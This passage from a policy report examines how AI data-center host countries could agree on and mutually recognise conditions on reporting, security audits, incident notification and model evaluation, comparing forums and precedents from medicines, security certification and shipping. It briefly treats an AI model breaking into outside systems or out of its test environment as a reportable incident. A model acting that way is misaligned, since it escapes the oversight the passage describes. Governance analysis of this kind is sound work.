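The main reply is that the hosts have too few chips to matter much. Their influence would depend on whether a test required for European or Japanese customers changed the model that everyone else uses. Schwab and colleagues cite two opposing views on this. Christoph (2026) argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write more documents for Europe. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market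 would cost too much. Iradukunda's argument is stronger for a test that a model can fail than for one that only produces a report.

A host can reasonably ask for access along with reporting, security and incident notification in the same agreement, because the last three impose little burden and help the host check what it is getting. If a developer offers guaranteed capacity in exchange for dropping inspections, the host has to choose between them. Japan and France seem most likely to take that offer, and Germany least likely.

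The ratings in the table are inferences from each host's laws and statements. They assume that the other hosts accept the same conditions.

| Host | Reporting | Security standards | Incident notification | Inspection and evaluation access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Likely | Likely | Likely; a law is under consideration | Evaluation likely, inspection uncertain |
| Canada | Uncertain; growth has priority | Likely | Likely, but needs a new duty | Evaluation likely, inspection uncertain |
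| Japan | Possible through guidance | Likely | Possible through guidance | Evaluation possible through guidance, inspection unlikely |
| South Korea | Likely | Likely | Possible, but needs a new duty | Evaluation likely, inspection uncertain |
| EU institutions | Likely | Likely | Likely; developers already have a duty | Evaluation likely, inspection uncertain |
| France | Likely if EU-wide | Likely if EU-wide | Likely; EU law applies | Evaluation likely under EU law, inspection unlikely |
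| Germany | Likely if EU-wide | Likely if EU-wide | Likely; EU law applies | Both likely if EU-wide |
| Nordic countries | Likely | Likely | Likely | Evaluation likely, inspection uncertain |

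## Which body could agree and run the conditions?

Most of the candidate hosts would probably accept at least part of the common package, but they have nowhere to negotiate it yet. They could use an organization they already belong to or set up a new one. They could also have one body write the conditions and another run them. Diplomats can draft the conditions in a few months, but running them means collecting reports and watching for waivers every year.

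A forum that agrees and runs the conditions needs the right members, a mandate that covers data centers, technical staff, the power to bind or monitor governments, and the ability to act if the US government objects. Suppose Arland, Belmark and Corvia have signed an agreement, and Arland's minister quietly lets a company skip its security audit. Belmark can respond only if somebody notices, understands what the audit would have checked, and has the authority to take the company off the fast track. An American official may also complain on the company's behalf.

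The forum only has to hold governments to their promises to each other. It doesn't need power over companies, because each host country can bind operators through its own laws and permits.

The United States can block decisions if it is a member and they require consensus. If it is outside, it can press the members one by one. Besides restricting chips or using security ties, it could demand stricter terms in cloud contracts, according to Brookings, or invoke Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds.

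### The Network

The Network already includes all five members of the smallest plausible coalition. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, so that public testing bodies could compare methods. After meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they replaced "safety" in the name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* linked the new focus to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

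Members have also tested models together. In late 2024 several institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 to see how small differences in method affected the results. A 2025 exercise covered AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

Differences in testing method can greatly change the results. Suppose a model solves each of a set of hacking tasks one time in ten, and its attempts are independent. An institute that allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of 10 percent, while one that allows ten attempts will report about 65 percent. Two hosts that used these results to decide on a permit could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

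The Network has started to settle such details. In February 2026 it published eight areas of consensus, listed in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They did not agree on how flexible a report template should be, and they left open which details evaluators should keep secret.

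The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had finished their first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the time they met in Seoul later that year. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. Under the guide, they should score every model by the same rules, record each change to the prompts and check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgments. The guide doesn't cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps its users, or how to interpret the results.

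A hosting condition would need several of these missing parts. The package's incident duty covers models that break into outside systems, which agents are most likely to do. If a permit depends on a test, someone also has to decide which results pass.

The members plan to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Some of their institutes have published advice that hosts could use. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold details that would help someone misuse a model. France's recommends starting with a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile, which would suit a host with a small testing body.

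The Network could therefore draft a test protocol, a report template and rules for sharing results, which together would cover most of the technical work needed for the package's evaluation duty. But the Network can't set the terms on which companies build data centers. Its guide isn't binding, and its members take part mainly through testing bodies, which don't issue building permits or control grid connections.

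The United States would also have a say in whatever the Network wrote. NIST, the American standards agency, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its testing center, CAISI, helps industry develop voluntary standards and would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. American officials with those instructions might support a better test, but they are unlikely to help write binding rules for American companies abroad.

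### The G7 and the OECD

The G7 has more political weight than the Network. Its leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, during Japan's presidency, and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Companies that follow the code are expected to test their models, share information about incidents and protect model weights, including through physical security. The code overlaps with much of the common package, but it covers a developer's general conduct and gives a host no information about a particular site.

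The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy market economies, handles the reporting. Since February 2025 companies have been able to fill in a standard questionnaire on how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to agree to take part. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD doesn't check the answers against company records.

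Hosts could add a page to this questionnaire for each large data center, listing the number and type of chips and the power they draw. An operator with sites in all five countries would then fill in one form instead of five. Because the form is public, the operator would send the names of its large customers to the host in confidence.

The G7 has several weaknesses as a place to negotiate. South Korea isn't a member, and the group has no permanent staff. The country that holds the presidency sets the agenda, and the United States is due to hold it in 2027.

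The OECD includes South Korea and has permanent staff and experience monitoring governments. Under its Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, a binding treaty, officials from member countries examine each other's laws and prosecutions and publish what they find. Hosts could check each other's permits in the same way. A review every few years would not catch a waiver immediately, but the minister granting it would know that foreign officials were going to read the permit.

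The OECD normally decides by consensus, and the United States is a member. Governments negotiated the global minimum tax there, and later an exemption for American multinationals. The OECD is therefore better suited to maintaining a form or organizing reviews than to negotiating duties that the US government opposes.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica covers the AI supply chain, including chips, energy and infrastructure. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to VOA (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counted 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan after a summit in June 2026. The EU joined that month, after France dropped its opposition.

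Canada is not a member of Pax Silica. Bean reports that critics also call it non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States, though he considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

At the June summit, 35 countries signed a statement on AI opportunity. The National reported that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarized the text as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A host could reasonably argue that a security audit helps growth because customers want their data protected, but that would be harder to argue for inspections of training runs.

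In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories. According to Brookings' account of the report, the draft treats the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that a country can't combine with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had launched in July. Kazakhstan had joined both groups. But the draft doesn't name China, and Brookings thinks the wording is broad enough to cover middle-power projects unrelated to China. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter, and the department declined to comment.

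Under that wording, an initiative would have to both duplicate Pax Silica's work and conflict with American expectations. An agreement among hosts on chip registration or model testing would duplicate very little of that work, but a separate security standard would overlap with it much more. Hosts that want to avoid a dispute therefore have a reason to pursue a security standard inside Pax Silica and the other duties elsewhere.

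Governments' later actions suggest that Washington tolerates some parallel work. In September, a month after the report on the draft letter, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing. In November all three signed a new Pax Silica declaration. Days later, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. But the September call imposed no duties on American companies, so Washington had little reason to punish anyone for endorsing it.

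### What the San Francisco Declaration could carry

The November text is the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States signed it on November 15, 2026. No other government was known to have signed by early December. The EU had not, although it belongs to Pax Silica.

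Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprinted the full text, in which the governments call AI "super intelligence". They declare that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure is a "shared endeavor". Sensitive technology is technology, including software and knowledge, whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Model weights would fit this definition. Critical infrastructure means the physical and digital systems that underpin the AI supply chain. The examples are mostly ports, transport and communications, along with the energy and computer systems they depend on. Data centers aren't mentioned, though the general definition is broad enough to include them.

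The governments also proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and security and resilience. At the signing event, they discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). That would be around May 2027.

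The group on security and resilience could write the standard for the package's security condition. The standard would have to specify what evidence an auditor needs before approving a site. The United States has its own reasons to want the standard because most of the model weights in these data centers would belong to American companies.

The same group could take on part of the incident duty. Thefts of weights and disappearances of chips are the kind of event the signatories want to prevent, and each would want to hear about those in other countries. A model that breaks out of its test environment without outside help fits less well, because the declaration is about hostile actors. The declaration does not provide for customer reporting or inspections of training runs.

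Pax Silica has a clear advantage over a coalition of middle powers because it includes several places where companies might build to avoid the conditions. If the United States, India and the Emirates required the same audit as Britain and Japan, a company could not avoid the audit by moving to any of them. Saudi Arabia and Malaysia were not among the members that The National listed, so companies would still have some alternatives.

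The initiative could also offer companies a benefit in return. Helberg announced a "Pax Pass", which would give trusted shippers of AI equipment faster processing in Panama. Member states could offer similar treatment to operators that pass the security audit. If chips were all that was holding up the opening of a large site, getting them even a few days sooner could be worth several million dollars.

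But Pax Silica has little visible capacity to run anything yet. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported that the State Department intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, but the outlet could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. For the Panama project, the department described a commitment of up to $50 million, while the public listing showed $0 in total funding. As of November 17, the outlet could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

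Someone would also have to approve auditors and decide what happens when a site fails an audit, and the declaration assigns neither task. Until Pax Silica has a body that can do both, hosts would have to adopt its standard and enforce it through their own permits.

### An agreement built around the EU

The EU has the strongest law and the most experience in getting foreign companies to follow it. Its AI Office can already fine developers, and a regulation would bind all member states, so a company could not use an offer from France to get weaker conditions from Germany.

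The EU could extend its conditions to partners the way it does for personal data. The European Commission examines another country's privacy law, and if it finds the protection adequate, companies can send data there without further safeguards. Britain, Japan and South Korea have this approval, as does Canada for its commercial sector. The Commission could judge a partner's hosting conditions in the same way and withdraw its approval if the partner started granting waivers.

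Approval would need to bring some benefit, and one possibility is access to the EU's planned AI Gigafactories. ECFR wants the EU to open these, as part of a middle-power club, to partners that contribute money and share their own computing sites. The Commission could limit this access to countries that keep the common conditions. The benefit will remain hypothetical until the EU has built the Gigafactories.

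An EU-centered agreement would give Washington no vote, but it would give none to partners such as Britain and Japan either. Britain would have to follow rules made by a union it has left, and Japan would have to put its unwritten guidance into a form that Commission lawyers could assess. The EU's own authority is also limited, because member states remain responsible for national security and national or local authorities decide most building permits. The agreement could work well for model testing, but it would need separate commitments from member states on access to sites.

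### A new group of hosts

The remaining option is a new group of only the host countries. William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, argues for "plurilateral" networks, in which some countries cooperate without waiting for everyone else. Chatham House reported in October that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had also called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI.

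The five hosts have not yet all endorsed the same text. Canada and the EU endorsed the September call for mandatory testing but did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, which Britain, Japan and South Korea signed. Those three were not among the first to endorse the call. The common package combines the declaration's security aims with the call's testing and incident reporting, so each host would have to accept measures from a text it has not yet endorsed.

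The group could start with a short agreement in which each government promises to put the four duties into its permits, publish the terms it gives every large data center, and notify the others before changing those terms. A small secretariat would check the permits against the agreement. With 30 employees at $200,000 each, it would cost $6 million a year, or $1.2 million per host.

The voting rule would matter more than the budget. If all five hosts had to agree that a member had broken the rules by granting a company a waiver, that member could block the finding. The other four should therefore be able to decide without it. Their finding could then automatically end the company's fast track.

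A treaty would make these promises binding but would take longer. The EU and its member states might all have to ratify it, and a single national parliament could hold it up. A political agreement could start within months and would still bind companies through national permits, but a new government could abandon it just as quickly. The hosts could begin with the political agreement and turn it into a treaty once they had tried it on a few projects.

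If the group had no American member, the United States could not veto its decisions. It could still pressure individual hosts, including Japan and South Korea, which depend on it for defense. If one host gave in, the others would face the problem from the five-host game, in which one departure can make it worthwhile for the rest to leave.

In a March report, Chatham House (2026) called international coordination "close to impossible" under current conditions, because the United States and China put national advantage first and middle powers are struggling with a widening gap in AI capacity. It advised governments to prepare in case an AI crisis creates an opening for coordination. Hosts could follow this advice with little effort by drafting the package now, even if they don't expect to adopt all of it. After a serious theft of model weights, ministers would probably want to act within weeks,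 which would be much easier with an agreed text.

### Could Britain lead it?

Britain has a good claim to start the work. It coordinates the Network and has a strong testing institute. Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead on a global AI agreement. Chatham House expects AI to be central to Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, and all five hosts belong to the G20.

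Burnham hopes to agree on a "pact" with common AI standards at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. His model is Gordon Brown, who brought governments together on financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Brown's 2009 London summit created the Financial Stability Board, which has a small staff and no legal power over its members but gets them to review each other's financial rules. A secretariat for hosting conditions could work similarly.

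The G20 also includes the United States and China, and Burnham would need both to accept a pact. According to the same report, few people know what form the pact would take, and Britain was likely to avoid any major step when it took over the presidency in Miami in December 2026. It planned private talks instead. One person familiar with the discussions spoke of something close to a "coalition of the willing". The report compared this with the coalition of that name for Ukraine, which has spent almost two years on security arrangements that are still not in place.

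Britain's ties to the United States might also make it hesitate to enforce its rules against an American company, even if the rules were good. On September 22, 2026, Burnham announced a partnership with Washington on AI and autonomous systems for defense. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) points out that Britain depends on American technology and that some British policymakers worry about deepening their reliance on an ally they don't trust.

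Britain could reduce this problem by sharing the lead with Canada or Norway, which have both endorsed mandatory testing. Both also have recent AI agreements with Britain, so officials in the three countries already work together. British officials could draft the text and provide much of the technical staff, while a partner chaired the committee that decides on waivers.

### Dividing the work

The ratings in the table are judgments based on each forum's members, past work and way of making decisions.

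| Forum | Right members | Mandate reaches data centers | Technical staff | Power to bind or monitor | Can act if Washington objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Yes, plus the United States | No | Strong on model testing | No | Unlikely |
| G7 | No South Korea | Only through a voluntary code | No permanent staff | No | Unlikely |
| OECD | Yes, plus the United States and many others | Possible through its questionnaire | Yes, mostly in policy and statistics | Good at monitoring | Unlikely |
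| Pax Silica | No Canada; includes some rival locations | Probably, for security | Not yet clear | No | No |
| EU-centered agreement | Yes, if partners accept EU rules | Yes, except for national security and most permits | Yes, but stretched | Strong inside the EU | Yes, at some cost |
| New group of hosts | Yes | Yes, if members agree | Would have to borrow or hire | Depends on the agreement | Yes, if members hold together |

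Each existing forum fails at least two of the tests, so a new group would have to make the main decisions. It could keep its staff small by leaving technical work to those forums. The Network would write the test protocol, Pax Silica the security standard, and the OECD the reporting form. The EU would put the duties into its own law, which would give the partners a detailed text to copy.

The hosts' group would decide what the other forums can't or won't handle. It would set the pass mark for a test, the rules for visiting a training site, the deadline for incident notices and the consequences of a waiver. These are also the decisions the United States is most likely to object to, so the group should be able to make them without American consent.

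This arrangement would still work if some of its parts failed. The Network's guide is public, so the hosts could keep using it even if the United States left or blocked further work. If Pax Silica's working group produced nothing by mid-2027, the hosts could write their own security standard from the rules they already apply to critical infrastructure. But they would then lose the chance to bind the Emirates and the United States to the same audit, and a company could again save money by building in either country.

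## Could one government rely on another's inspection?

An approval valid in every host country would depend on mutual recognition, an agreement by which one government accepts another's inspection in place of its own. Governments already do this for medicine factories and have related arrangements for security products and ships.

### What a government would be accepting

Suppose Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a model solved 30 of 100 hacking tasks. Japan's institute can accept the result or, if it has doubts, give the same model the same tasks. Members of the Network have made such results easier to accept. According to AISI, they agreed that reports should describe each evaluation separately and include estimates of uncertainty.

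Japan can also accept that British inspectors are competent. Its officials can check this by reading the inspectors' training records and watching them work, and the assessment should hold for several years unless the inspectorate loses staff or money.

It is much harder to accept a finding that a particular British site complies with the rules. Nobody can repeat the inspection exactly, because the guards, software and customers may have changed by the time a second team arrives. The inspectors also had to judge whether a weak lock or a gap in the access log mattered. Since the British government may want to keep the operator's investment, Japan has to believe that the inspectors would have reported bad news. Japan therefore has to trust their methods, skill and independence.

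### Medicine factories

Drug regulators inspect factories to check hygiene, record-keeping and quality control. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to rely on each other's inspections, but they never fully implemented the agreement, according to the European Medicines Agency's guide *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). In 2017 they replaced the agreement's section on medicines with one that required each side to assess the other's inspectorates before relying on them.

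*Decision No 1/2017 of 1 March 2017 of the Joint Committee* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017) lists seven criteria for an inspectorate: the legal power to inspect, rules on conflicts of interest, the ability to assess risks, oversight of the factories on its territory, enough resources, trained inspectors, and the means to act against bad products. The inspectorate does not have to follow the same procedures as its foreign counterpart.

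The EU had to assess one inspectorate, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and finished in June 2017. The FDA had to assess one or more inspectorates in each of the 28 countries that were then EU members. Each country sent the FDA four inspection reports, the training files of the inspectors who had carried out those inspections, a list of factories, and the report of an audit that the FDA could attend as an observer. Two FDA teams reviewed the material and had 70 days for each country's files after translation.

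Recognition of inspections began on November 1, 2017. Germany was not included until June 2019, and Slovakia was the last to be included, on July 11, 2019, four days before the deadline for completing the assessments. After that deadline, the new text could have lapsed.

Even between recognized inspectorates, accepting a report means relying only on its "factual findings". The importing side still judges the factory under its own law. It can reject a report that contains inconsistencies, ask for a new inspection or, in exceptional cases, send its own team. Either side can suspend an inspectorate without the other's consent if it gives its reasons in writing. Each European inspectorate needs a new audit every five to six years to stay recognized.

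The agreement seems to have reduced duplicate work. Before it, the EU and the FDA sometimes inspected the same factory in the same year even if it had a strong record, and the FDA now describes such duplication as the exception. The FDA accepted 144 inspections under its recognition agreements in fiscal year 2022 and 187 in 2023, according to ECA Academy's *More FDA Inspections again*. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* gives 392 routine inspections for fiscal year 2025, 368 of them in the EU, although the two sources may count differently. The FDA still inspected 227 EU sites itself that year, but that total includes makers of medical devices, which the agreement doesn't cover, so it doesn't show how many drug factories were inspected twice.

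The two sides have extended the agreement slowly. The FDA finished assessing the EU's veterinary inspectorates only in May 2026, and the agreement still doesn't cover human vaccines. These regulators could show each other years of past inspections, whereas the AI hosts would be starting with new inspectorates.

### Security certificates

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of computer products, such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory tests the product, a national body issues a certificate, and the other members of a mutual recognition arrangement accept that certificate. The standard's seven assurance levels measure how thoroughly evaluators examined a product. A higher level doesn't necessarily mean the product is more secure.

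Members accept each other's certificates only up to a set level, which was level 4 under the arrangement of May 2000. The current arrangement, from September 2014, generally stops at level 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. The arrangement also covers certificates that follow a collaborative protection profile, a detailed set of requirements that experts have written together for one type of product.

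The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* says that recognition should rest on the "achievable common level" of these profiles. The committee wanted evaluation results that members could compare and reproduce at a reasonable cost. Hosts would likewise have to decide which data center inspections to accept from each other. They could probably agree quickly on checks of doors, cameras and visitor logs, but they might want to inspect a site themselves if it stores a frontier model's weights.

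Some Common Criteria members accept certificates without issuing any. Cyprus joined on these terms in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. A small host country could likewise rely on other countries' inspections until it had its own inspectors.

### Ships

A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, must ensure that the ship is safe. Many flag states leave the inspections to private bodies called recognized organizations. Under the Paris Memorandum, maritime authorities in Europe and Canada also inspect foreign ships that call at their ports. They enter the results in a shared database and use each ship's risk profile to decide whether to inspect it.

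Paris MoU members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, detained 688 ships until the owners fixed the problems, and banned 19, according to Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non-compliance*. Paris MoU (2026) puts the detention rate at 4.18 percent, up from 4.03 percent in 2024. Inspectors look for risky ships, so the detention rate is not an estimate of the share of all ships that are unsafe.

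The authorities also keep records on whoever vouched for the ship. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2025) sorts flag states into white, grey and black lists. It also ranks recognized organizations whose ships have had at least 60 inspections in three years. According to the Paris MoU, the rankings feed into each ship's risk profile. If an organization passes substandard ships, its other customers can expect more inspections.

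Port authorities can check a foreign ship because it has entered their territory, but a data center never leaves its host country, so a foreign inspector needs an invitation. Ships can also avoid the system by staying out of members' ports, as the chairman and secretary-general of the Paris Memorandum complained in Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body*. A developer that serves European customers from a data center outside the coalition would similarly escape inspection.

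### A procedure for data centers

The hosts could begin with a common checklist that specifies the evidence an inspector needs. For example, the inspector could pick 20 former employees at random and confirm that the operator canceled each one's pass within a day of departure. A vaguer item, such as "Access to the chip halls is secure," would leave too much room for interpretation.

The five hosts would then assess each other's inspectorates, using criteria like the seven for medicines. If each host assessed the other four separately, that would take 20 assessments. A joint team would need only five, and at the FDA's pace of 70 days each it could finish in about a year. Either approach would take more assessments if several EU countries had their own site inspectors, since the FDA had to assess the EU's inspectorates country by country.

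New inspectorates would have no past reports to submit, so they would have to produce the evidence through joint pilot visits. The local team would lead each visit while inspectors from two other hosts filled in the checklist independently. If one team passed an item that another failed, they would rewrite the item or retrain the inspectors. After about four visits, each inspectorate would have as many reports as the FDA asked for.

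A recognized inspectorate could then issue a certificate that all the hosts accept, valid for, say, three years. It would state which halls the inspectors saw, how many chips they found, which version of the checklist they used and what they did not examine. Each year, the hosts would choose some certified sites, partly at random and partly by risk, for a spot check by a mixed team. They would have to agree to these visits in advance, because a government that could refuse individual visits would be most likely to refuse when it had something to hide.

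If a spot check showed that an inspectorate had missed or hidden a serious problem, any host could stop accepting its new certificates. Under the medicines agreement, documents issued before a suspension normally stay valid unless there is a health or safety concern. Hosts could copy this rule, so an operator with a sound building would not lose its approval because of a dispute between governments.

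### One operator in three countries

Suppose an American cloud company has 12,000 chips in Britain and 15,000 in Japan that serve models to local customers, and 40,000 in Norway that it rents out for training. All three sites use the same software for passes, passwords and activity logs. Checking these company-wide systems takes 25 inspector-days, and checking each building takes another 35.

The British government keeps some public data at the Norwegian site, and the other two governments also want assurance about all three sites. If each government inspected everything itself, the company would receive nine site visits and the inspectors would spend 390 days on them. With mutual recognition, one team would check the company-wide systems and each country would inspect its own site, which would take 130 days. Foreign observers and spot checks would add 20 days, for a total of 150.

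In January, British inspectors lead the check of the shared systems, and one Japanese and one Norwegian colleague join them. The team finds that some employees' passes still worked a week after the employees left. The company fixes the software, and the team tests it again before anyone issues a certificate.

The three inspectorates visit the buildings in February and March. Norway compares the chips in the halls with delivery records and the site's power use. Japan may not meet the first of the seven criteria, because its guidance might not give inspectors a legal right to enter the building. It could ask the company to grant that right by contract, with the certificate lapsing if the company refuses entry. The British and Norwegian governments would have to decide whether to accept this arrangement until Japan passed a law.

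In September, the operator's records show that one customer in Norway has used 35 million chip-hours on a single job without declaring a large training run. If each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, the package's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is about 69 million chip-hours, so the job is about halfway there. If it has been running on all 40,000 chips, it took a little over five weeks to get this far, and Norway has about as long to act before it crosses the threshold. Norwegian inspectors ask the customer for a declaration and invite a British evaluator to help them check it.

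In November, a mixed team on a spot check finds 2,000 chips in a British hall that the certificate doesn't list. Britain has 30 days to explain. If the operator installed the chips after the inspection and forgot to report them, it has broken the rules, but the British inspectors have done nothing wrong. If the inspectors knew about the hall and left it out, Japan and Norway can stop accepting new British certificates.

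### What a certificate can cover

What customers compute in a data center changes every day, much faster than the building does. The medicines agreement deals with a similar problem by treating factories and batches separately. Inspectors check the factory from time to time, but an EU importer can skip repeat tests on a batch of American medicine only if the manufacturer has certified that batch. Data center hosts could likewise certify the site for three years and require a separate record for each very large training run.

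| Part of the common package | What other hosts could accept | What would require a new check |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | That the operator has a reliable way of counting chips and large customers | A count that doesn't match deliveries or power use |
| Security standards | That the building and its access controls meet the checklist | A major change to the site, or three years |
| Incident notification | That the operator has a working procedure; one notice on behalf of all hosts | Any serious incident or a failed drill |
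| Inspection and evaluation access | The record of one training run and the test results for one version of a model | A new run or a new version of the model |

This procedure suits security best. Reporting needs less of it, since a host can accept another's figures without a visit if someone has checked how the operator calculates them. To test incident reporting, inspectors could tell staff on a Sunday night, as a drill, that model weights have been stolen and see whether a notice arrives within 72 hours. The medicines agreement requires each side to keep an alert system for defective products, and hosts could pass on incident notices in the same way.

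Training runs are the hardest part because inspectors have to establish what the chips were computing. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 technical methods by how close they are to use. Billing records are available now and show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Power meters can reveal a large job but can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. Tamper-resistant counters that record each chip's operations would provide better evidence, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

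Inspectors can also use software to guess from power and network use whether a job is AI training. Ansari reports 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who try to disguise their work. Even if no customers did, it would raise many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 jobs at a site are training runs and the software misclassifies 5 percent of each type. It would flag about 48 training runs and about 48 other jobs. That would help inspectors decide which customers to question, but another government shouldn't accept its results as proof.

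Other hosts could therefore accept a Norwegian record that a declared run took place on certain dates and used a certain number of chip-hours. They shouldn't treat it as proof that no undeclared run took place. A customer could also split its work among several countries, and no inspectorate would notice unless the hosts combined their reports.

### Secrecy and clearances

An inspection report that describes every weakness in a building would help a thief, and it might also reveal the operator's customers or a developer's training methods. Under the medicines agreement, a government that asks for an inspection document receives it within 30 days. Data center hosts should share less by default. The certificate could list only the results, and the full report could stay in the host country. Cleared inspectors from the other hosts could read it there in a secure room. Operators could replace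 customers' names with codes until a customer crossed a reporting threshold. Ansari describes a proposal under which cloud companies count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings without looking at the customer's data or code.

Some halls may be used for military or intelligence work. Japan and Norway, unlike Britain, are outside the Five Eyes, so a Japanese inspector's clearance might not be valid at a British site. The hosts should agree on a list of cleared inspectors in advance. They could leave classified halls out of joint visits, provided the certificate states how many chips those halls contain. Otherwise an operator could avoid inspection by calling much of the building classified. American officials may also audit a site under an export licence, but the hosts shouldn't assume they will see the results.

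### Liability

If thieves copied a developer's weights from a certified Norwegian site, the developer might sue the Norwegian government. If Norway had to pay for every theft its inspectors failed to prevent, it might stop issuing certificates, or issue them only to the safest sites. The certificate should state that it records what inspectors found on a certain date and that the operator remains responsible for security. Each government would also remain responsible for its own decisions, as it does under the medicines agreement.

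The hosts would need a separate rule for damage during a visit. If a Japanese inspector accidentally shut down part of a British data center, the operator would lose money and might not know whom to sue. Britain could handle the claim and recover the cost from Japan later. The agreement shouldn't protect an inspector who deliberately hides a problem or sells what he learned.

### Too few inspectors

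Even established inspectorates struggle to keep their staff. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that FDA drug investigators had generally been leaving faster than the agency could hire. Partly as a result, the FDA carried out 36 percent fewer inspections in fiscal year 2023 than in 2019. The agency attributed the departures to factors including pay, workload, poor training and frequent travel.

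Mutual recognition would reduce the travel, since most inspections would be close to home, but it wouldn't raise inspectors' pay, and people who understand large AI clusters can probably earn more from the companies they would be inspecting. The hosts could pool their specialists and charge operators for visits. At $2,000 a day, the 150 inspector-days in the three-country example would cost the company $300,000, very little compared with the package's illustrative $20 million a year per site. Inspectors should also have to wait before taking a job with an operator they have inspected.

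A host country without enough inspectors could use another country's. Under the medicines agreement, when the FDA wants to inspect a factory in an EU country whose inspectorate it hasn't recognized, that country can ask a recognized European inspectorate to do the inspection. Finland could similarly ask Norway to inspect a data center, although the Norwegian inspectors would need authority under Finnish law.

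### The most lenient inspectorate

An operator can choose who inspects a data center only by choosing where to build it. If all hosts accept each other's certificates, a country with lax inspectors can attract investment without formally waiving any condition. The company in the example could also ask the most lenient of the three governments to check its shared systems. The hosts should therefore decide which government does that check, and rotate the role.

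They could also rank inspectorates, as the Paris Memorandum ranks flag states, but most hosts have too few large sites for a ranking to be reliable. If a fifth of a country's sites break the rules, inspectors who visit ten at random and catch every violation they see will still find none about one time in nine. With 60 visits, that chance falls below one in half a million. A small host could therefore honestly report no violations for a year even though many of its sites break the rules.

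Private security auditors would build a record faster if they worked in several countries. The hosts should score each auditor across all its sites and assign auditors to operators, because an auditor that depends on an operator for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. For government inspectorates, spot checks would provide better evidence. A foreign team would examine the same hall soon after the local team. If the local team repeatedly passed items that the foreign team failed, the other hosts could suspend recognition without waiting for 60 inspections.

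## Do trade agreements allow such conditions?

Most of the candidate host countries have signed trade agreements that limit what they can require of foreign technology companies. An American operator that objects to a hosting condition can ask the US government to invoke these agreements, even if the inspectorate enforcing the condition is honest and competent.

Four promises in trade agreements matter for data centers. A government may promise not to require companies to keep their computers in its territory, so that a bank in Arland can use a cloud site in Belmark. It may promise not to demand the source code of foreign software before the software goes on sale. It may promise to treat foreign companies no worse than its own. It may also promise not to attach certain conditions to an investment, such as buying local parts or handing technology to a local company.

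### Requiring a data center and regulating one

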